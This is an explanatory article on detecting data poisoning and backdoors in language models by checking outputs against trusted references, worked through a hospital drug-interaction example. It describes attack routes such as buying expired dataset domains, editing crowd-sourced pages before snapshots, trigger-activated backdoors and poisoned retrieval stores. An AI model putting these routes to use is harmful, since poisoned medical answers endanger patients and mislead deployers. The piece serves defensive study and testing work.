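# Detecting data poisoning in language models by comparing their outputs with trusted references

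## What data poisoning does to a language model and how an output check works

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the resulting model behaves as an attacker wants. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns mostly from text, and much of that text comes from public web pages that almost anyone can write or edit. An attacker who gets false or slanted passages into the training text can change the model's answers.

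One defence against data poisoning is to question the finished model regularly and compare its answers with trusted information. The results are easy to misread because models give wrong answers for many reasons besides an attack, and a poisoned model can pass even a long test.

### How planted text gets into a model

Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, developers run the model over billions or trillions of tokens and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. Nobody marks which sentences are true. If the training text often advises patients on warfarin, a blood thinner, to avoid ibuprofen, "avoid" becomes more probable in that context.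 If someone adds enough pages with the opposite advice, the probabilities shift towards it. In *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a viewpoint article on health systems, Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that models have no inherent ability to recognise and disregard poisoned data.

Fine-tuning comes next and uses far less text, which developers choose with more care. They train the model on example conversations so that it answers questions instead of continuing a passage. Often they also train it on pairs of answers with the better one marked. An attacker can add bad examples or change which answers are marked as better. *Data poisoning*, by the security company Vectra AI, explains that this changes what the tuned model treats as a good answer. Goh and colleagues cite an experiment by Wan and colleagues in which just 100 poisoned examples made a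 model produce biased outputs whenever a certain phrase appeared in the prompt.

An attacker can poison pretraining data without access to the developer's computers, by publishing a page and waiting for a crawler to collect it. Some datasets are lists of web addresses. The attacker can improve the odds by buying an expired domain that is still on such a list, so that the next download fetches the attacker's content, or by editing a crowd-sourced site just before the dataset builders take their snapshot. Vectra AI cites a 2023 estimate that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either of two large image-and-text datasets. Data inside a company are harder to reach because the attacker first needs write access, for example through a stolen password or an account with too many permissions.

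An attack needs fewer than 300 planted files, according to *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026). Similarly, in a 2025 experiment summarised by Vectra AI, 250 poisoned documents compromised models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters alike. The number of documents stayed constant while the datasets grew, so the poison rate, the share of the training data that is poisoned, fell without weakening the attack. But the attack made the models produce gibberish, which the researchers thought unlikely to pose significant risks in the most advanced models. These figures may not apply to a believable false statement about a drug, which has to compete with all the true statements about that drug in the training data. In a separate medical experiment cited by Goh and colleagues, misinformation in 0.001% of training tokens made harmful answers more likely.

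Fine-tuning on clean data does not reliably remove the effects of poisoning. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a behaviour during pretraining, and it survived every later stage of clean training.

### A false fact, a backdoor and a slant

The simplest result of data poisoning is a false fact that the model states to everyone. For example, a hypothetical hospital assistant might recommend ibuprofen as a safe painkiller for patients on warfarin, when the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) calls this an identity trigger, meaning that the attacker leaves the user's input unchanged. The planted behaviour appears on ordinary questions about the subject, so one well-chosen question can expose it.

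A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when its trigger is present in the input. For example, the assistant might normally give correct advice about warfarin but recommend ibuprofen if a question names a particular clinic. Early attacks used meaningless strings such as "cf" as triggers. Later attacks use a property of the text, such as its sentence structure, which Fendley and colleagues call a meta-trigger. Attackers judge a backdoor partly by its attack success rate, which for a backdoor is the share of test inputs containing the trigger that produce the planted behaviour. They also want the model to perform normally on all other inputs, because a drop in performance would raise suspicion.

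A slant is a planted preference or tone that shows in what a model chooses to say and how it says it, and it can be present even if every statement is true. For example, a poisoned assistant asked to compare two equally effective painkillers might dwell on the merits of one maker's product and the side effects of the other's. Fendley and colleagues include attacks that shift the sentiment of a model's output and attacks that bias its answers to particular prompts. Such attacks have no fixed wrong sentence to search for, so researchers need a function that scores how strongly an output has the planted property.

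These effects can combine, since a trigger can make the model state a false fact or give a slanted answer. They still require different tests. To find a false fact, the tester needs a reliable source on the right subject. To find a backdoor, the tester needs an input that contains the trigger. A slant may show only when the tester compares many answers with some standard of fair treatment.

### Why people check outputs as well as data

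Reading the training data would be more direct, but it often isn't feasible. Goh and colleagues call comprehensive screening by domain experts impractical and prohibitively expensive for datasets of the current size. The text may also no longer exist in the form used for training, because web pages change and companies delete their copies. In other cases, the developer may never have released the data. Hu and colleagues point out that fine-tuning data are usually private.

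A hospital that rents a model over the internet can ask it questions and read the answers, but typically has neither its training data nor its parameters. Without them, the hospital can't use several techniques on Vectra AI's list of offline methods, such as influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a given output, and activation clustering, which sorts training examples by the internal activity they produce in the model.

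In *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of security risks, advises developers to "validate model outputs against trusted sources to detect signs of poisoning". OWASP also recommends monitoring a model's behaviour and using thresholds to pick out anomalous outputs.

That is the 2025 wording. OWASP (2026) published a new edition of the list in August and moved the risk from fourth place to fifth, as LLM05:2026. The new entry, as quoted by Vectra AI, is broader, covering cases in which "an adversary (or unsafe process) manipulates data or model artifacts" and warning that "poisoning is not limited to 'training data' in the traditional sense". According to Vectra AI, the 2026 guidance calls for records of where datasets and models came from, verifiable signatures, and continuous validation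 of data integrity. The training company HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide to the new edition, describes behavioural testing alone as weak assurance, because a backdoor can lie dormant until its trigger appears.

The two editions are consistent. An output check is one layer of defence, and it may be the main one available to a customer without access to the data. Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act will also require technical measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning in high-risk systems. According to Vectra AI, the requirement will apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

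### The check in five steps

OWASP gives this advice in half a sentence, without specifying which sources to trust, what to ask the model, or how much disagreement should cause concern. Staff at the hospital with the poisoned assistant have to decide all of this without knowing about the false fact on warfarin and ibuprofen.

1. They choose a reference. The pharmacy department maintains a table of drug interactions, which lists warfarin with ibuprofen as a combination to avoid. This becomes the trusted reference, meaning the facts, documents or earlier answers that the hospital takes as sound. It should not come from the same web text as the model's training data, or the two could share an error and agree.

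2. They ask questions. The staff turn each of the 300 most serious interactions in the table into a question, and they word each one in several ways. A model may pass on "Can a patient on warfarin take ibuprofen?" and fail on a case about a 70-year-old with a sore knee and a long medication list. Goh and colleagues argue that corrupted reasoning is more likely to surface in complex cases than in examination questions. They offer no experiment for this, but the precaution costs little. Each question starts a fresh conversation under the same settings, and the staff ask it more than once, because models usually choose their words partly at random.

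3. They compare. The assistant answers that ibuprofen is a reasonable choice for a patient on warfarin, and the table advises against it. The comparison has to work on meaning, since "ibuprofen is suitable with warfarin" and "ibuprofen is not suitable with warfarin" differ by a single word. The result might be a verdict (agrees, contradicts, not covered) or a number.

4. They set a threshold, the point at which a result becomes an alarm. For a dangerous interaction, one contradiction in five attempts may be enough to call in a pharmacist. For a question about tablet colours it would not be. A strict threshold catches more bad answers and also wastes more of the pharmacists' time, so the staff tune it on answers that experts have already judged, and they fix it before the real test begins.

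5. They repeat the test, on a schedule and after every update from the vendor, with the same questions, and they keep the dated answers. OWASP (2026), in a separate guide to data security published in March, also asks for constant monitoring and validation from early development through to deployment. A single run reveals that the assistant is wrong about ibuprofen today. The record can show when the error first appeared.

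The check detects the poisoning in this case because the 300 questions covered warfarin with ibuprofen. If the poisoning had involved a combination the questions didn't cover, the assistant would have passed.

### Wrong, changed or poisoned

An alarm means an answer conflicts with the reference. If the reference is right, the answer is wrong, which is what matters to the patient. But models also produce wrong answers without any attacker. Goh and colleagues mention inaccurate and outdated information online, which can bias a model even though nobody planted it for that purpose.

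The interaction table cannot show whether the model has changed. For that, the hospital needs earlier answers to the same questions, recorded under the same settings. Even then, a difference may come from an update that improved the model, or from new hidden instructions that the vendor placed at the start of each conversation. A model that was already poisoned when it arrived will give the same wrong answer in the first test and the fiftieth, so comparing its answers over time will not reveal the poisoning.

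Calling the model poisoned is a claim about cause and intent, and the evidence for it usually lies outside the model's answers, such as planted documents in the training set or the trace of an account that altered them. Several other attacks would produce the same sentence about ibuprofen. Fendley and colleagues distinguish data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker interferes with the training procedure and gives the victim a finished model. Goh and colleagues describe attackers who directly edit the parameters of a freely available model without changing its benchmark scores.

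The model itself may be intact. Many assistants search a document store before they answer, and planted documents there can mislead a sound model. In one experiment that Vectra AI cites, attacks succeeded 90% of the time when five malicious texts per target question were added to a store of millions. The distinction matters because the hospital can delete a bad document in minutes, whereas a poisoned model may need retraining or replacement. Goh and colleagues warn that people may also make the opposite mistake and take a defect from before deployment for an attack on the running system.

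OWASP's 2026 phrase "or unsafe process" is meant to cover accidents as well as attacks. That broader meaning is sensible for someone deciding whether to withdraw an assistant, but the narrower one, which requires a deliberate act, is safer for someone deciding whether to accuse a supplier.

### Measuring how well a check works

Before people rely on a check, they need to know how often it misses bad answers and how often it flags good ones. Suppose pharmacists read 1,000 of the assistant's answers and find 50 bad ones, and the automatic check flags 60 of the same 1,000.

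| | Bad answers | Sound answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 930 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are right, here 40 of 60, or 67%. Recall is the share of bad outputs that the check catches: 40 of 50, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of sound outputs that the check wrongly flags, 20 of 950, or 2.1%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall,

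F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which comes to 73%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures, so a check cannot earn a high F1 by flagging everything. F1 does hide which of the two is low, though. A hospital would probably accept extra false alarms in exchange for fewer missed errors, and should look at the figures separately.

Precision also depends on how common bad answers are. If only 5 answers in 1,000 are bad, the same check, with 80% recall and a 2.1% false positive rate, catches 4 of them and wrongly flags about 21 sound answers, so its precision falls to 16%. A precision figure from a laboratory test in which half the answers were bad is therefore a poor guide to the check's precision in a hospital.

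The same arithmetic applies to whole models. If few models in use are poisoned, most alarms will have another cause. The share that is poisoned is unknown. Vectra AI searched several major industry surveys and Stanford's 2026 AI Index for a figure on how often data poisoning occurs and found none.

### What a test without failures can prove

Suppose the staff draw n questions at random from some large pool and every answer is right. The true failure rate, p, need not be zero. If each question fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

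(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n, this bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 30 questions and no failures, the exact bound is 9.5% and the approximation is 10%. With 300 questions and no failures, they are 0.99% and 1%. To bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000, the staff would need about 30,000 questions without a failure.

The calculation assumes that the check detects every failure. If its recall is 80%, it raises an alarm on 0.8p of the questions, and the bound after 300 questions without an alarm is 0.99% divided by 0.8, or about 1.2%. The calculation also assumes that the questions are drawn independently. Asking one question 300 times bounds the failure rate for that wording but provides little evidence about other wordings.

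An assistant with a low failure rate can still make a serious error. A hospital that stocks 1,000 drugs has 499,500 possible pairs. If the assistant is wrong about exactly one of them, a random sample of 300 pairs has a 0.06% chance of including it, and a 1% bound on the failure rate would be true but would not help the staff find the error. The staff therefore worked through a list of the most serious interactions instead of sampling from all of them, so their result covers only the interactions on that list.

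A more basic problem with backdoors is that the bound applies only to the pool the questions came from. If no question in the pool mentions the clinic whose name triggers the backdoor, the true failure rate within the pool may be zero, even though the rate could be close to 100% on questions that name the clinic.

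## Choosing a trusted reference and keeping it sound

Any fault in the reference can cause errors in the output check. The hospital's interaction table works well because pharmacists maintain it and each entry gives a definite answer, but it covers only one kind of question. To check advice on doses, diagnosis or new treatments, the staff need other kinds of reference, each with different gaps.

### Five kinds of reference

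Expert-written questions and answers are the easiest reference to use. The tester asks the model each question and compares its reply with the expert's answer. A match confirms that the model can answer that question correctly, but gives little evidence about how it answers others.

A knowledge graph is a database of facts stored as triplets (subject, relation, object), such as "aspirin, may treat, headache". UMLS and BIOS are two large medical ones. Software can look up thousands of triplets quickly, and repeating a lookup in the same version always gives the same result. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning* (2025) describes a check that compares a model's answers with fixed relations of this kind. But a plain triplet cannot record the dose, the patient's age or the exceptions. Knowledge graphs are also better at confirming statements than at refuting them. Razniewski,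 Arnaout and colleagues explain in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) that most graphs store only positive facts and cannot record that a statement is false.

Curated document collections, such as clinical guidelines and drug labels, include conditions and exceptions, but someone has to find the right passage and decide whether it supports the model's answer. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) used a language model to turn 16,501 Cochrane reviews into questions with verdicts. Cochrane is an organisation that gathers and weighs the studies on medical questions. Two annotators, one of them a physician, checked 100 of the verdicts and judged 92% correct, so the conversion had added errors.

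Live web search has the widest coverage and can confirm recent events. But the same search may return different pages next week, so two tests of an unchanged model can disagree. The pages also vary in quality. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) reports that six chatbots, asked common questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy, directed users to potentially misleading information from private medical providers. A checker that searches the web could find the same pages and count them as confirmation of the chatbots' answers.

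Niwa, Yamada and colleagues reduced this risk in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) by fixing a list of 1,397 acceptable web domains before they searched. The list includes Japanese government departments, universities, newspapers and listed companies. It excludes anonymous blogs but not poor pages on approved sites.

The last kind of reference is a baseline, a set of answers recorded from an earlier model that the tester believes is clean. A baseline can cover any question, even one with no single right answer, such as a request to compare two painkillers. Comparing new answers with the baseline shows whether they have changed, but not whether the earlier answers were right.

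The five kinds also differ in what they cost to maintain and in how they age.

| Reference | Upkeep | How it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-written questions | Expert time for every new or revised item | The answers stay the same while the facts change |
| Knowledge graph | Staff or software to extract, merge and correct triplets | New facts are missing, and withdrawn ones remain until someone deletes them |
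| Curated documents | Licences, downloads and removal of old editions | A new edition changes the advice while old copies stay in the collection |
| Live web search | Search fees and a list of acceptable sites | Pages change or vanish, so nobody can reproduce an old verdict |
| Baseline | Storage, and a new recording after each accepted update | Legitimate improvements make new answers differ from the recorded ones |

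### Accuracy

An inaccurate reference makes the check flag sound answers and pass bad ones. Even careful question sets contain mistakes. SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI, has at least two source pages for every question, each from a different person. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) first removed near-duplicates from the set and balanced its topics, which left 1,218 questions. It then discarded 145 of these (12%) because the sources conflicted or the question was ambiguous.

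Inspecting every entry by hand is slow. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) describes a faster audit, in which four language models flag suspect entries and people examine only those. However, this audit could miss an error that all four models share.

Volunteers can keep a reference current at low cost, but with some loss of accuracy. *CommunityFact* (2026) takes its verdicts from Community Notes, the corrections that users add to posts on the social network X. In an audit, 90.3% of these verdicts agreed with independent ones. If a tenth of a reference's entries were wrong, a model that answered 300 questions correctly would still set off about 30 false alarms. That may be tolerable when comparing the overall accuracy of two models, but it would make a single poisoned fact hard to find.

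### Currency

If a reference is out of date, a model can lose marks for correct answers. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined questions whose answers can change over time in five popular test sets. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the stored answers were out of date. One set, from 2023, still gave China as the most populous country, so a model that correctly answered "India" would be marked wrong. The percentages are approximate because the current answers came from an automated search that was about 90% accurate.

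Medical references also go out of date. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the questions collected by Vladika and colleagues more than once, and its verdict had changed on 512 of them, a third. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,709 changes between successive editions of clinical guidelines. Of these, 541 were additions, for which the old edition has no entry. Another 152 altered a dose or schedule, so a correct new answer may contradict the old edition. False alarms from outdated references are likely to cluster just after a vendor retrains the model on newer text, which is also when any new poisoning would first appear in its outputs.

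Adding the new edition without removing the old one creates a different problem, because a model may notice a change without fully applying it. Zeng and colleagues gave 14 language models an old recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98% of cases but fully incorporated it in only 78%. The models were writing recommendations rather than checking them, but a checker that uses a language model to read documents could make similar mistakes, so it is safer to show it only the edition in force.

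Every entry needs a date. Niwa and colleagues tied each verdict to the day they collected the evidence, because 46% of their questions had answers that could change. The hospital can add a second date by which a pharmacist must review the entry again.

### Coverage

Even an accurate and current reference is no help with a fact that the test never reaches, like the one wrong drug pair among 499,500. Suppose instead that there are 10,000 facts about drugs that a model ought to know, and an attacker has poisoned one of them. The staff choose 500 facts at random and test each one. The chance that they test the poisoned fact is

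500 / 10,000 = 5%.

The test will miss the attack in 19 cases out of 20, even if the reference and the comparison are both perfect. To have a 95% chance of testing the poisoned fact, the staff would need to test 9,500 facts.

If the staff test the same 500 facts every month, the chance that they test a single poisoned fact stays at 5%. If they draw a new 500 each month without repeating any, they cover 60% of the facts in a year and all of them in 20 months. An attack that poisons more facts is easier to find. With 10 poisoned facts, a single round has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of testing at least one.

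Cost limits how many facts the staff can verify. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 for each claim that people verified from scratch. At that price, verifying 500 facts would cost $3,750 and verifying 10,000 would cost $75,000. If the reference holds only 6,000 of the 10,000 facts, testing against it cannot check the other 4,000.

A large set of questions can still cover a subject poorly. Haas and colleagues report that SimpleQA contained 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. A hospital could make the same mistake by writing 100 questions about warfarin and none about insulin. Attackers are also unlikely to choose facts at random, since they usually want to sell a particular product or cause a particular harm. That is another reason to include the most dangerous facts first and sample only from the rest.

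### When the reference has no entry

A statement by the assistant may be true even if the reference doesn't contain it. Database researchers call this the open-world assumption. *Machine Knowledge* (2020) gives the example of a knowledge graph with 500 songs by Bob Dylan. If the graph has no information about the national anthem of Vanuatu, the correct output when someone asks whether Dylan wrote it is "don't know", even if the idea seems absurd.

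The opposite rule, the closed-world assumption, treats anything missing from a reference as false. It suits a complete list, such as a company's register of employees, but fails for most medical references, which have gaps. Razniewski and colleagues attribute such gaps to incomplete sources, inaccessible documents, limited staff time, and software that misses facts in the text it processes. The best extraction software they cite found only 75% of the relations in a standard test.

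A compromise is to assume that if a graph has any entry for a subject and relation, it has all of them. This works for a person's birthplace, because everyone has only one. It would be a bad rule for the conditions a drug treats, because if the graph contained only "aspirin, may treat, headache", the checker would reject the true statement that aspirin may treat fever.

A checker will often return "not found" even when its search works. Niwa and colleagues had an average of nine candidate pages for each of their 1,913 claims, and only two claims had none. Yet the annotators could neither confirm nor refute 29% of the claims. A checker would overwhelm the staff with alarms if it treated all of these claims as false, but would leave more than a quarter of the claims unchecked if it treated them as true.

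Missing evidence may also turn up later. Of the 512 Cochrane questions whose verdicts changed, 237 had previously been rated "not enough information", and the latest review settled all 237. In 2011, for example, reviewers could not tell whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019 they had enough evidence to conclude that the drugs may help, though perhaps only slightly.

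A checker thus needs at least three possible results: supported, contradicted and not found. Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, argues that a system which verifies information must have defined rules both for missing evidence and for conflicting evidence. The hospital's rules could work as follows:

- The checker reports "not found" separately and counts it neither as a pass nor as a failure.
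- It then searches a second reference. If that one settles the matter, its verdict stands, provided that the checker can show the passage.
- If two references conflict, or if neither has an answer and a mistake could harm a patient, a pharmacist decides.
- Absence counts as evidence only where an expert has marked the reference as complete.

The last rule follows what Razniewski and colleagues call a completeness assertion, a formal note that a defined part of a database has no gaps. For example, the pharmacists might certify that the table contains every known serious interaction with warfarin. If the assistant then warned of a serious interaction that was not in the table, the checker could reasonably flag the warning as wrong. If the drug had no such note, the checker would label the warning "not found".

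### Independence from the training data

A reference that shares the model's errors can't reveal them, but independent references are hard to find because good references are public and developers train on public text. Vladika and colleagues searched the public training data of the model OLMo 2 and found the name of Cochrane's journal 144,493 times. Older Cochrane reviews appeared more often than recent ones.

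Cochrane is still useful as a reference despite this overlap, because a model's answer is wrong if it contradicts a current, accurate review. Agreement is weaker evidence, though, because the model may have memorised the review's conclusion and still give bad advice to a patient whose case depends on it. Testers can reduce this problem by writing new cases and keeping them off the web.

Errors can also enter the medical literature and spread from there into both the model and the reference. Maxim Topaz, a health researcher at Columbia University, told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机*, that his team had screened about 2.5 million biomedical papers for references to publications that do not exist. The rate rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026, and 98.4% of the affected papers had been neither corrected nor retracted. Review articles, on which clinical guidelines depend,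 had a higher rate than other papers. A sentence with an invented citation may still be true, but it lacks the evidence it appears to have.

Two references are not independent if one was copied from the other. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that mistakes in well-known test sets reappeared in later sets that reused their questions. Testers should therefore trace each entry to its origin before they count agreement as confirmation. An earlier model from the same vendor is often the least independent reference, since it probably learned from much of the same text as the model being tested.

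### Attacks on the reference

An attacker may also target the reference directly. *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues) showed that fabricated papers can corrupt medical knowledge graphs built from published research. *Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that false documents can cause errors in fact-checking systems that retrieve their evidence, and that existing defences were ineffective.

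A corrupted reference can do more damage than a missing one. Comparing outputs against it would pass the poisoned answer and flag the correct one, and staff might then damage a sound model while trying to fix it.

### Protecting the reference

The hospital should test against a fixed, dated copy of the reference rather than the live source. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and other American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, recommends using checksums to detect unauthorised changes to data. A checksum is a short code computed from a file. With a secure method, changing even one digit of a dose produces a different code. Staff compute the code when they approve the file and again before each test. They should store the approved code separately from the file, because an intruder who can replace both will leave no mismatch. A matching checksum shows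 only that the file has not changed since it was approved, so it cannot reveal errors that staff missed at that point.

Live web pages have no approved original, but the staff can save the pages behind each verdict so that anyone who doubts it can read what the checker read. Niwa and colleagues gave all their annotators the same stored pages and recorded the passage behind each decision.

Only a few people should be able to edit the reference, and neither the model under test nor its vendor should have edit access. The NSA also recommends that editors digitally sign their revisions and that the change log allow additions but not deletions. If a false entry appears, staff can see whose account added it and restore the previous version.

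Requiring independent sources to agree makes an attack harder. The NSA suggests accepting web data only when it appears on many different sites, since an attacker would have to alter many of them. It calls decisions about which domains to trust ad hoc and insufficient, which seems to conflict with the approved list used by Niwa and colleagues, but the agency was writing about enormous training sets. A hospital with a few thousand entries can use an approved list and also require its sources to agree, for example by accepting a dose only when it matches in the drug label, a clinical guideline and the hospital's own table. Yang and colleagues found that knowledge graphs built from peer-reviewed articles resisted poisoning better than those built from preprints, which authors post before peer review, and that larger and more varied graphs also resisted it better.

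Information about the source can help as much as information about the claim. Schlichtkrull gave 19 language models misleading documents in 60 fictional scenarios and asked whether to include each document in a summary for a user. Without protection, the models passed on between 62% and 98% of the documents. A fact-check of the content reduced this to between 3% and 77%, and a warning about the source reduced it more for every model, to between 0% and 50%. With both, the worst model passed on 32%, and eight models passed on none. Someone has to research and write those warnings, so a reference should record who published each document and why the staff trust that publisher.

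Software can also look for signs of poisoning in a model's internal activity as the model reads retrieved documents. *RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) caught about 98% of the answers that came from poisoned text, with a false positive rate of about 1%. Where poisoned text is rare, even that rate would make most alarms false. The tests used older models with at most 13 billion parameters, and a hospital that rents its model usually can't see the internal activity.

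People still have to review changes before a new version of the reference goes into use. The software lists every addition, deletion and altered number, and a second pharmacist checks each against its source. The staff can then compare the assistant's saved answers with both versions. If the comparison method is consistent, any change in verdict must come from the reference, because the answers are the same. Twenty changed verdicts about one manufacturer's drug would be a good reason to delay the update. For crowd-sourced sites, the NSA similarly recommends holding edits long enough for review before releasing a snapshot. It warns that reviewers may miss subtle edits that look valid, so the most dangerous entries need confirmation from a separate source as well as a second reader.

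## Measuring whether two answers mean the same

Once the hospital has a sound reference, the staff need to check whether the assistant's answers have the same meaning, even when the wording differs. The usual tools are embeddings, entailment classifiers and language models used as judges. Embeddings need by far the least compute, but they are poor at detecting changes in negations and doses, where a small change in wording can harm a patient.

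### From a sentence to a list of numbers

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) describes it as a position in a space with many dimensions, where texts with similar meanings lie close together. An embedding model produces the list in three steps:

1. It splits the sentence into tokens and looks up a starting list of numbers for each one.
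2. It adjusts each token's list to fit the tokens around it, so that "cold" gets different numbers in "a cold room" and "a heavy cold".
3. It combines the token lists into one list for the whole sentence, often by averaging them.

A model's final list has the same length for every text. In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, Opitz and Michail (2026) tested 24 models whose lists ranged from 384 to 4,096 numbers. A single number in the list usually means nothing to a person. Developers train the model on pairs of texts, adjusting its parameters so that similar texts get similar lists and dissimilar texts get different ones.

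Cosine similarity then compares two lists by the angle between them. For embeddings A and B,

cos(A, B) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|A| × |B|),

where |A| is the length of A, the square root of a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ².

Real embeddings are too long to work through by hand, but vectors of three numbers are enough to show the method. For A = (1, 2, 2) and B = (2, 1, 2), multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. Each vector has length √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3, so the cosine similarity is 8 / (3 × 3) ≈ 0.89, which corresponds to an angle of about 27 degrees. Doubling every number in B would not change the similarity, because it depends only on direction. For A and C = (2, −2, 1), the sum is 2 − 4 + 2 = 0, so the two vectors are at right angles and their similarity is 0.

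Two methods from 2019 made such comparisons common. Sentence-BERT, by Reimers and Gurevych, gives each sentence one embedding, which software can store and reuse. BERTScore instead embeds each token, matches it with the most similar token in the other text, and averages the similarities. This gives precision in one direction and recall in the other. Researchers still use BERTScore, for example to compare types of paraphrase in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026).

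Many of the leading embedding models are now adapted language models with billions of parameters. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee, 2026) compared 26 embedding models with ten general language models on 37 tasks. On the ten tasks that measured how well a model's similarity scores followed human ratings, the best embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, scored 88.8 out of 100, and the best language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 88.5.

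### Same topic, different claim

A model can score well on sentence-similarity tasks without being able to recognise whether two answers agree. In one standard set of sentence pairs, human raters give two texts some credit for sharing a topic, and a pair can score 0.6 out of 1 even when important information differs. A checker that compares a model's answers with trusted references has to be stricter than this.

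| Change | Answer | Agrees? |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "The patient's stomach hurt because she had taken 400 mg of ibuprofen." | Yes |
| Negation | "Taking 400 mg of ibuprofen did not cause the patient's stomach pain." | No |
| Dose | "Taking 4,000 mg of ibuprofen caused the patient's stomach pain." | No |
| Cause and effect | "The patient's stomach pain caused her to take 400 mg of ibuprofen." | No |

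All four answers are about the same patient, drug and symptom. Only the paraphrase agrees with the reference, and it shares the fewest words with it.

*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its negation. Nine embedding models scored the paraphrase's similarity to the original between 0.82 and 0.95, and the negation's between 0.93 and 0.97. Eight models scored the negation higher, and the ninth scored both at 0.95. Cao also ran a larger test on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Even among the pairs with the highest ratings, the sentence was closer to its paraphrase than to its negation in only 77% of cases.

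Negations can be even harder to detect in long sentences. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence about research grants, in which funding "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original, while a negated version scored 0.98.

Numbers cause a similar problem. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 financial questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number, for example 20% and 5%. On average, thirteen embedding models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The problem may extend to drug data. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports similarities above 0.97 between statements about trials of the cancer drug erlotinib that gave different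 effective concentrations (10, 20 and 50 nanomolar).

Opitz and Michail tested whether closer quantities get closer embeddings. In two popular models, "2.5 kilograms" was more similar to "7.5 kilograms" than to "3 kilograms", apparently because 2.5 and 7.5 look alike as text. The best of the 24 models put 75% of such comparisons in the right order, while guessing would get 50%. Equal quantities in different units, such as 1 metre and 100 centimetres, did not reliably get similarity scores close to 1. An embedding check could therefore pass a tenfold overdose, or flag a correct dose because the assistant used a different unit from the reference.

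Jina AI, a company that makes embedding models, reports a score of 0.90 for a pair with cause and effect swapped, "The rising temperature melted the snow" and "The melting snow cooled the temperature". "Coffee tastes better than tea" and its reverse scored 0.95. Averaging the token lists partly explains these scores, since an average is the same in any order. But models that do not average have the same weakness, which the company attributes to how developers train them. Jina AI chose these pairs to illustrate failures, and the models are no longer new.

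Larger tests confirm the weakness but differ on which change is hardest to detect. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail et al., 2025) tested 29 embedding models on thousands of altered sentences. The altered sentence scored at least as high as a genuine paraphrase in 21% of cases when the change swapped who did what to whom, 29% when it added a negation, and 31% when it replaced a word with its opposite. *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias et al., 2026) made similar changes but compared the English sentences with translations into more than 275 languages, and found negation the easiest change to detect. Results also got worse with longer texts. On one dataset, accuracy fell by 16% from sentences to paragraphs, where each altered paragraph had only one changed sentence.

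### Why embeddings can rank answers backwards

Changing one word is often enough to reverse an instruction, while a paraphrase that keeps the meaning may replace nearly every word. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) measured this difference in short software and clinical instructions. A reversed instruction shared about 72% of its vocabulary with the original, and a faithful rewrite shared about 6%. A score that depends mostly on wording will therefore rank the reversal as the better match.

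Frias also audited a filter in a working AI system that was supposed to stop rewritten instructions from changing meaning. The filter raised an alarm if the similarity between the original and the rewrite fell below 0.60, but it caught none of 56 harmful changes, all of which scored at least 0.83. One of them changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" for participants with chest tightness, and scored 0.96. The filter did worst on changed quantities and on weakened obligations, such as "must" becoming "should".

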